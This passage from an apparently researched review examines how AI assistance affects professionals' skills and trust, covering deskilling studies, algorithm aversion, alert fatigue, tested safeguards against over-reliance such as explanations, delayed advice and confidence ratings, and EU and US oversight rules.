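The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying. This removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, which probably left a control group that was better at fractions. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

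In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the control group, which never had AI. This suggests that hints do less harm, but the gap may also reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. People who had the AI and chose not to use it solved 89%. Not using it can hardly have made them better than people who had none, so the groups must have differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the earlier test were similar.

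Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. People who don't struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. But each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. Participants also had no money at stake and, unlike a doctor with a difficult patient, could skip a hard problem.

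*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People improved most when they had no AI, less when AI help was costly, and least when it was cheap. The evidence is weak because the difference between the group with cheap help and the group with no AI could easily have arisen by chance.

### Accountants who lost their system

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show people forgetting something they once knew well. Lenharo describes a 2018 study that comes closer. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

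The accountants' system did not use AI, and it did the work for them, so the case is closer to AI-generated work than to a risk score. The study also covers only one group, so it can't show how common such forgetting is. But more than ten years without practice explains forgetting much more convincingly than three months in which doctors still did half of their work unaided.

### People who learn from AI

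AI can also teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The program was from the same product line as the one in the study by Budzyń and colleagues.

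Frequent alerts may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more slowly and thoroughly. The result is less certain than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the comparison is between three doctors and three others. One unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference.

A randomised experiment with students provides stronger evidence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who had access to AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it, and part of the advantage remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

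This is the opposite of the result for the engineers, although both groups used AI to learn something new. How people use an LLM may matter more than whether they have one, but the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing people who chose different ways of using it. A better test would randomly assign some people to receive only explanations and others only answers.

### When lost skill matters

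Some skills are not worth keeping. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most accept this because they nearly always have a phone. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if its patients did better overall.

Whether the gain from AI outweighs the loss of unaided skill depends partly on how often the aid is available. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection from 28.4% to 36.5%, the average gain in the 20 trials, but detection without AI falls to 22.4%. If AI is on for a share s of colonoscopies, the overall rate is 36.5s + 22.4(1 − s). This exceeds 28.4% when AI is on for more than about 43% of colonoscopies, so a hospital that nearly always has it would have a much higher detection rate than before.

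In the actual Polish figures, however, detection with AI on was only 25.3%, so if AI caused the whole change, patients would have been worse off than before even with AI on every day. The argument that an aid is nearly always available therefore works only if people do better with the aid than they did before they had it.

Even a reliable aid will sometimes be unavailable, for example when a hospital's computers fail or a doctor moves to a clinic without it. Less obviously, the program may run normally but do badly on unfamiliar cases. Pedersen and colleagues note that abnormal tissue can look different in people with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the training data may not have prepared their program for this. These patients depend more on the doctor's own search, and the program doesn't warn the doctor of this.

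People also need skill to check the system's advice. In the earlier example, the system was right in 90% of cases, and a user who corrected 40% of its errors brought accuracy down to 89.5%. If that user had corrected 60% before their skill faded, accuracy would have started at 91.5%. A hospital might not notice a drop of two percentage points, even though the user would have gone from improving the system's decisions to making them worse. The engineers' weakness at diagnosing errors is therefore worrying, because they would need that skill to check code an AI had written.

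Hospitals also need skilled people to evaluate new versions of a program, because counting the polyps it missed requires someone who can find them without its help. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes "at a massive scale".

The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors who have merely been searching less carefully could probably recover quickly. Doctors who never learned to search would need training, and the hospital would need someone who still had the skill to teach them.

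## How trust in a system forms, fails and spreads

A doctor who can no longer do a task unaided has little besides trust in the system to guide them. That trust is warranted if the doctor's reliance matches how reliable the system is. This can mean relying more on a good system than on a poor one, or accepting a system's right advice more often than its wrong advice. Someone can do the first without the second, like the nurse in the earlier example who could not tell right advice from wrong.

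What people say about their trust in a system may not match how they behave, and most medical studies of trust have relied on what people say. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. People rated their own trust in 41 of these, and 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the AI. Only 6 checked whether trust matched the system's accuracy. Strong and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say how far stated trust differs from actual reliance.

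### Distrusting advice but accepting it

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a small pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 doctors. They were given 21 short fictional cases, each with an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale, then learned whether it was right.

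On average, participants rated wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than right advice before learning that it was wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They did not accept 112 of the 680 right ones, but in 26 of those cases they had not answered within the 45-second limit. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.4 to 3.6 at the first wrong recommendation, but 16 of 34 participants still accepted it.

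This doesn't prove that those 16 people accepted advice they distrusted. They may have trusted it completely while the other 18 gave it very low ratings. The rating measured more than trust, because one of its three questions was about how likely the participant was to act on the advice.

The participants' judgement helped, since they made the right choice in 66% of cases and would have been right in 48% if they had always accepted the system's advice. But diagnosis isn't usually a nurse's job, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong more than half the time.

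Trust also seemed to carry over from one case to the next. Participants who rated one recommendation a point higher than others did tended to rate the next one about a quarter of a point higher. Some people may give higher ratings throughout, so this doesn't prove that one recommendation affected trust in the next. Over the 21 cases, trust declined in one set and stayed about level in the other. Choudhury and colleagues also cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after people used a system that performed badly.

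### Abandoning an algorithm that does better

Algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, can persist even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. In the best-known demonstration, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people predicted from application data how well MBA students had done. Before the paid round, participants were shown the accuracy of their own predictions, a statistical model's predictions, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay.

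People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across this and four similar studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put people off their own predictions. The pattern was the same when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Because Dietvorst and colleagues chose at random who saw the model's results, the findings are evidence that seeing the model's errors reduced trust in it, at least within one session.

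The reaction was partly reasonable, because people who expected a sophisticated model had good reason to be disappointed. Its predictions of the students' percentiles were off by 23 on average, and guessing the 50th percentile for everyone would miss by about 25 if the students were evenly spread. But people's own predictions were off by 27, and they should have based their choice on how the model's error compared with theirs. When the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, the model was off by about 4 places and people by about 8, yet seeing the results still made people less likely to choose the model.

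### Preferring an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. They had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The result was similar for predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academics to forecast the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

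The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the earlier studies who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent. Preference also depended on the alternative. When choosing whose estimate would determine their pay, 88% of people preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

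People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still trust it too little. In one experiment, participants moved their estimates 34% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, when they should have moved nearly all the way because the advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. A group of 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person, and with an algorithm's advice they forecast less accurately than members of the public did.

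### When each reaction occurs

Whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a human can depend on how each is described. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another by changing only the descriptions. They noticed that earlier studies finding aversion had usually compared the algorithm with a doctor or other expert, while those finding appreciation had compared it with ordinary participants. People who prefer a doctor to an unnamed computer program may be making a sensible guess about which is more competent.

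Trust also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes an analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people rely more on algorithms, relative to other people's answers, as a task gets harder. The recommendation itself can also matter. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, AI advice to invest had no significant effect on experts, who thought such a judgement required tacit knowledge that AI couldn't use, but they were more willing to accept advice not to invest.

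Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, found that people avoided an algorithm more after an obvious mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. They similarly avoided a person who made the same obvious mistake, which suggests that some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is ordinary caution about a bad adviser. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found a reason for avoidance that applies more to algorithms, which people assume can't learn from their mistakes. That assumption is often false, but a hospital's model doesn't learn from an error unless somebody retrains it.

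Studies also define algorithm aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice as aversion, and reports that this was more common than following wrong advice among both US military cadets and the public. As with the hiring professionals, ignoring correct advice shows under-reliance but not necessarily aversion to algorithms. Different measures can also give different results within one experiment. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's but agreed with it just as often.

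### How much people adjust

Even when people adjust their trust in the right direction, they may not adjust it enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought that chance was worth, so someone who expected a 90% success rate should have bid 45 cents.

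| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid matching the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

From the best version of the tool to the worst, its value fell by 20 cents but the bids fell by only 6. People undervalued the best version most and came close to the right price for the worst. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. But if that doubt had cut every chance of success by 40%, the bids should have been 27, 21 and 15 cents, which is still a fall of 12 cents. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it is reasonable that people did not change their minds completely.

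Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff often show their distrust of a warning system by dismissing its alerts. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts without considering them after seeing too many that don't matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors and other staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these alerts clinically insignificant. If each alert took a minute to read and assess, staff would spend 48 minutes per admission to find about four that mattered.

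A busy doctor could reasonably decide that the time is better spent on something else, but then the four important alerts go unread with the other 44. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true ones too. The habit might well persist even if the alerts improve, because clinicians who no longer read them won't notice. Most drug alerts come from fixed rules, but predictive models can create the same problem. At Michigan, about seven in eight flags from the first Epic Sepsis Model were false.

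Measured override rates for drug interaction warnings are high, ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. These rates don't show how much alert fatigue there is because, like acceptance rates, they don't distinguish staff who dismiss only the unimportant alerts from staff who dismiss alerts at random.

The reasons people give for overriding an alert are more informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, apparently in primary care. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60%. In about nine in ten of those overrides, the reason they selected was a plan to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Some may not have followed through, but the reason they gave was not that the alert was useless. *Hospital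 Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* likewise cautions that an override may be a justified clinical decision.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises more direct evidence of fatigue, from a study of UK hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But busy wards may have both more alerts and more hurried nurses, which could also explain the difference. The study compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that anyone's trust fell. Showing that would require following the same staff from when their hospital switched the alerts on.

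### What patients think

Doctors may also worry that patients will think less of them for consulting an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. If patients react this way, a doctor might avoid a useful tool, or use it without telling them.

*Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* summarises experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge on medical AI. People were less likely to use healthcare that involved AI and would pay less for it. They also responded less to differences in how well providers performed, so evidence of accuracy may do little to reassure them. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that AI will overlook what is unique about each patient. According to MIT Sloan, people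 are similarly reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, although AI does at least as well as humans.

The worry has some basis, since a risk score leaves out whatever nobody recorded. But a patient who wouldn't want a diagnosis from AI might still accept one from a doctor who had consulted it. These experiments measured attitudes at only one time, so they show that trust in medical AI was low, not that it had fallen.

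### Public trust over time

The clearest evidence of change over time suggests that trust in AI is growing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. On average, responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations more negative than responses to the alternative. With a gap that size, a random person's rating of the alternative would be higher than another random person's rating of the AI about 56% of the time. In the most recent years, the gap was close to zero. Responses to AI were more negative in areas such as public safety than in business.

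The experiments involved different people and different kinds of AI in different years, so they don't show how any one person's trust changed over time. They also concern consumers, who can usually choose another product, whereas a family can't choose another tax authority.

A public failure such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might well reduce trust in automated decisions. In the school-board experiments, civil servants who took part weeks after the government resigned over the scandal followed the algorithm's scores less often than citizens had a year earlier. This may reflect a loss of trust, but nobody had tested the civil servants before the scandal, and they may always have been more sceptical than other citizens.

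To measure how much a failure damages trust, researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions before and after it. Preferably, they would also survey a country that had no such failure, because confidence in government changes for many reasons. Surveys would still measure only what people say about their trust. A parent who says the tax authority is untrustworthy may still have to apply for benefits, so it would also help to know whether eligible families had stopped claiming.

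## Which safeguards help people catch a model's errors

Someone who trusts a system the right amount will still accept wrong advice if nothing about the case reveals the error. Researchers have therefore tested ways to make errors easier to notice, starting with the popular idea of explaining each prediction.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the US law school entrance exam. The researchers chose material on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the exam. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short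 argument for the exam.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the exam but raised it on the book reviews, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there obvious.

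Bansal and colleagues point out that in several earlier studies that seemed to show explanations help, the AI was more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI did so 87% of the time, and people with the AI's explanations reached 75%. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

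Users can see exactly how a simple enough model works, which might make it safer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same prediction, but only some people also saw the weight the model gave to each feature.

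People who saw a model with just two weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. The last apartment they priced had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. This weakens the case for using readable models to catch errors during routine use. The result may not apply to experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, as doctors did with the pneumonia model and its asthma rule, because they have more time and a different task.

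### Heat maps and a biased model

Explanations of a biased model's predictions did little to improve clinicians' diagnoses. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each case included a chest X-ray. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray most affected the prediction.

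| Advice shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may therefore be useful, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave about 4 points of harm.

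The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the maps, which highlights bone outside the lungs. To use it, a clinician has to notice the bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model is responding to age. Someone in a hurry might mistake it for a slightly inaccurate picture of the lung. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and likewise found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations.

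### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they gain from being right. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Reading the AI's argument about an exam question takes about as long as thinking about the question, so people may skip the argument.

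In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted the route. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced this over-reliance on the largest mazes, where finding the route unaided was hard work. Over-reliance fell more with a highlighted route than with written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to use. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

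In these mazes, the highlighted route to a wrong exit always crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error. Heat maps and SHAP values offer no similar check, because they describe what affected the model's prediction, and that description can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. A better medical equivalent would be evidence for the conclusion itself. If an LLM's summary lists a penicillin allergy, a link to the note recording it lets a doctor check in seconds. Such links would not help a doctor notice an allergy that the summary left out.

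Some LLM explanations may help people catch errors by giving them something to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Their accuracy improved most when the LLM set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can compare a step such as "the lesion has a smooth edge" with the image, which may be why the step-by-step format helped more. The steps can help even if they don't match the model's real computation, as long as the radiologist can check each one.

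### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this, which it calls "cognitive forcing functions". One group answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and its advice came with an explanation.

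| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Delaying the advice reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. It didn't raise overall accuracy, because the table implies that people did worse when the AI was right, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time with delayed advice and 72% with immediate advice. Delaying advice is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

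People rated the systems that delayed advice as more complex. On the meals the AI got wrong, they tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that let staff choose might end up with the least protective version. People who enjoy demanding mental work got most of the benefit. The researchers did not report how long each decision took, but waiting 30 seconds per image would add 50 minutes to a session of 100 images.

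Other results on this approach are mixed. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated every price before they heard about the model. Those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than similar people in the earlier experiments, though this compares separate groups. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

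### An AI that criticises the clinician's reasoning

If the doctor answers first, the AI can also comment on that answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used special instructions to make GPT-4 assess the case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 US doctors in the trial worked on the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

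| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These gains are much larger than the 2-point gain in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the doctors' experience with such tools could also explain part of the difference, since only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so their rise from 75% to 82% includes any gain from simply looking at the case again.

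The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about 10.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5 for the others. The time difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to a minute and a half and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

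These results don't mean that seeing the advice first is safer. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order would help doctors catch them. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so its influence usually helped. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

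The AI's opinion was also less independent when it came second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if the AI had seen them and 3% of the time if it had not. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when the AI was instructed to ignore it. A critic that tends to agree with the doctor is least useful when the doctor is wrong. A developer could avoid this by having the AI assess the case before it receives the doctor's answer and criticize that answer afterwards.

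### Warnings about particular cases

A system can flag the advice people should doubt, so that they don't have to check everything. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a message that pointed out apartments with unusual layouts. With this message, people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistake about as well as those who could not.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the group's earlier trial with GPT-4o, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each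 recommendation.

The rating was the average from three LLMs made by different companies. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered plan, each model gives a percentage for its confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green only if it is 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85% and give a red light, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% give orange. Doctors would probably see green rarely, because it requires a rating of 100% from all three models.

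Doctors given the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most encouraging result for a safeguard against LLM errors in medicine, but the trial tested the accuracy notice and the ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The published result also combines all six cases, so some of the gain may come from doctors accepting more of the correct recommendations rather than catching more errors.

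The ratings may also work less well on ordinary errors. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other LLMs might easily recognise a mistake that no LLM would have made. If ChatGPT makes a mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and rate it highly. The warning system is also a predictor, so it can miss errors and flag correct advice, and doctors who learn to look for red may check the orange cases less. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so doctors had little chance to get used to good advice.

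### What trials of trained doctors can show

All the doctors in the nudge trial had received at least ten hours of training in using LLMs, and those in the earlier trial had received 20. *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of the earlier trial, lists lessons on what LLMs can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output. Flawed advice still lowered the doctors' scores, so the course did not fully protect them.

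However, neither trial can show how much the training helped. In the earlier one, trained doctors scored about 12 points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. The course prevented about half the harm if the same errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, but none if that drop would also have been 12. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that made doctors reject everything would look like a success.

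Some teaching exercises include practice with an AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Practice may need to include feedback on the system's specific errors, but even that may not be enough. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine mentions an experiment in which people used an algorithm for several rounds and had an explanation of it, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

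### Passing difficult cases to a person

A model can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, so that the person has no wrong suggestion to follow. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is right in 679 (97%) of the 700 cases where it is most confident and in 221 (74%) of the other 300. If a doctor accepts the advice in the 700 cases and gets 80% of the other 300 right without advice, the total is 679 + 240, or 919. If the doctor gets only 70% of those 300 right, the total is 889, which is worse than the 900 from following the system every time.

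The doctor's usual accuracy is a poor guide to which of these will happen, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. Wilder and colleagues (2020), cited by Everett and colleagues, trained a model to detect cancer in lymph nodes, aiming to make it most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to have it learn when to leave a case to them. Training such a model requires data on its future users' mistakes, which may change once those users start working with it.

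Withholding advice when a model is unsure also works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that systems will hand unusual cases to a person among several "flawed assumptions". For example, a network that has learned to recognise a hospital from its X-rays can be very confident and wrong at a new hospital.

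The person also needs enough time to take over. The Parliament Magazine describes how a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A doctor usually has longer, but a similar problem can arise if a ward system gives no warning about a patient and doesn't show whether it classified the patient as safe or made no prediction.

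### Local checks, overrides and practice without AI

Hospitals and agencies can find some errors that individual users can't. Before putting a system into use, they can run it silently on their own cases and compare its predictions with what happened. Ten flags were too few for one nurse to tell a positive predictive value of 12% from one of 24%. Two hundred flags would contain about 24 true cases at 12% and 48 at 24%, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure. Hospitals and agencies can use this local check to detect dataset shift and poor calibration and to set the threshold, but they can't detect a bad proxy label by checking the predictions against that same label.

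Missed cases take more work to count. On the invented ward, 10 of the 865 unflagged patients were ill, so a reviewer who examined 100 of them at random would expect to find about one who was ill. The hospital would have to review far more patients or wait for later diagnoses, as the Swedish mammography trial did with interval cancers.

Once a system is in use, records of staff overrides are informative only when combined with patient outcomes. Suppose 12% of a system's flags are correct and staff reject half of all flags. If 12% of the patients whose flags were rejected turn out to be ill, staff are choosing no better than chance. If 3% of those patients are ill, compared with 21% of the patients whose flags were accepted, staff are adding useful judgement. The acceptance rate is 50% in both cases. This comparison works best for illnesses already present at the time of the flag, because staff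 who act on a correct warning may prevent a future illness and make the warning look false.

Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill people need to notice errors. The evidence is weak, because doctors in both the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations without AI, yet their unaided detection fell only in the Polish study. Turning off a helpful program also means some patients miss its benefit. A hospital could instead have doctors practise on stored videos with known findings, which would measure their unaided skill without affecting patients' care. But doctors who know they are being tested may search more carefully than usual, so good results would not show how they behave on an ordinary day.

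### What the EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many in hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, explain that this oversight is mainly meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

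The article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since errors still misled the trained doctors in the error-seeding trial. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's study, pairs of students working together caught no more errors than students working alone, but separate checks might do better.

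Corrêa and colleagues identify gaps in the Act. It divides the duties between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, and gives little guidance on how that organisation should supervise its overseers. It also doesn't specify how long oversight should last. Corrêa and colleagues warn that transparency and explanations, which the Act treats as aids to oversight, can increase over-reliance. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support that concern.

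These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. In the original Act, this second group included many medical devices.

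Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of January 2026, software that meets four conditions does not need the agency's approval before sale. One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation. It does not cover whether busy clinicians actually do so, or whether they catch errors when they do.

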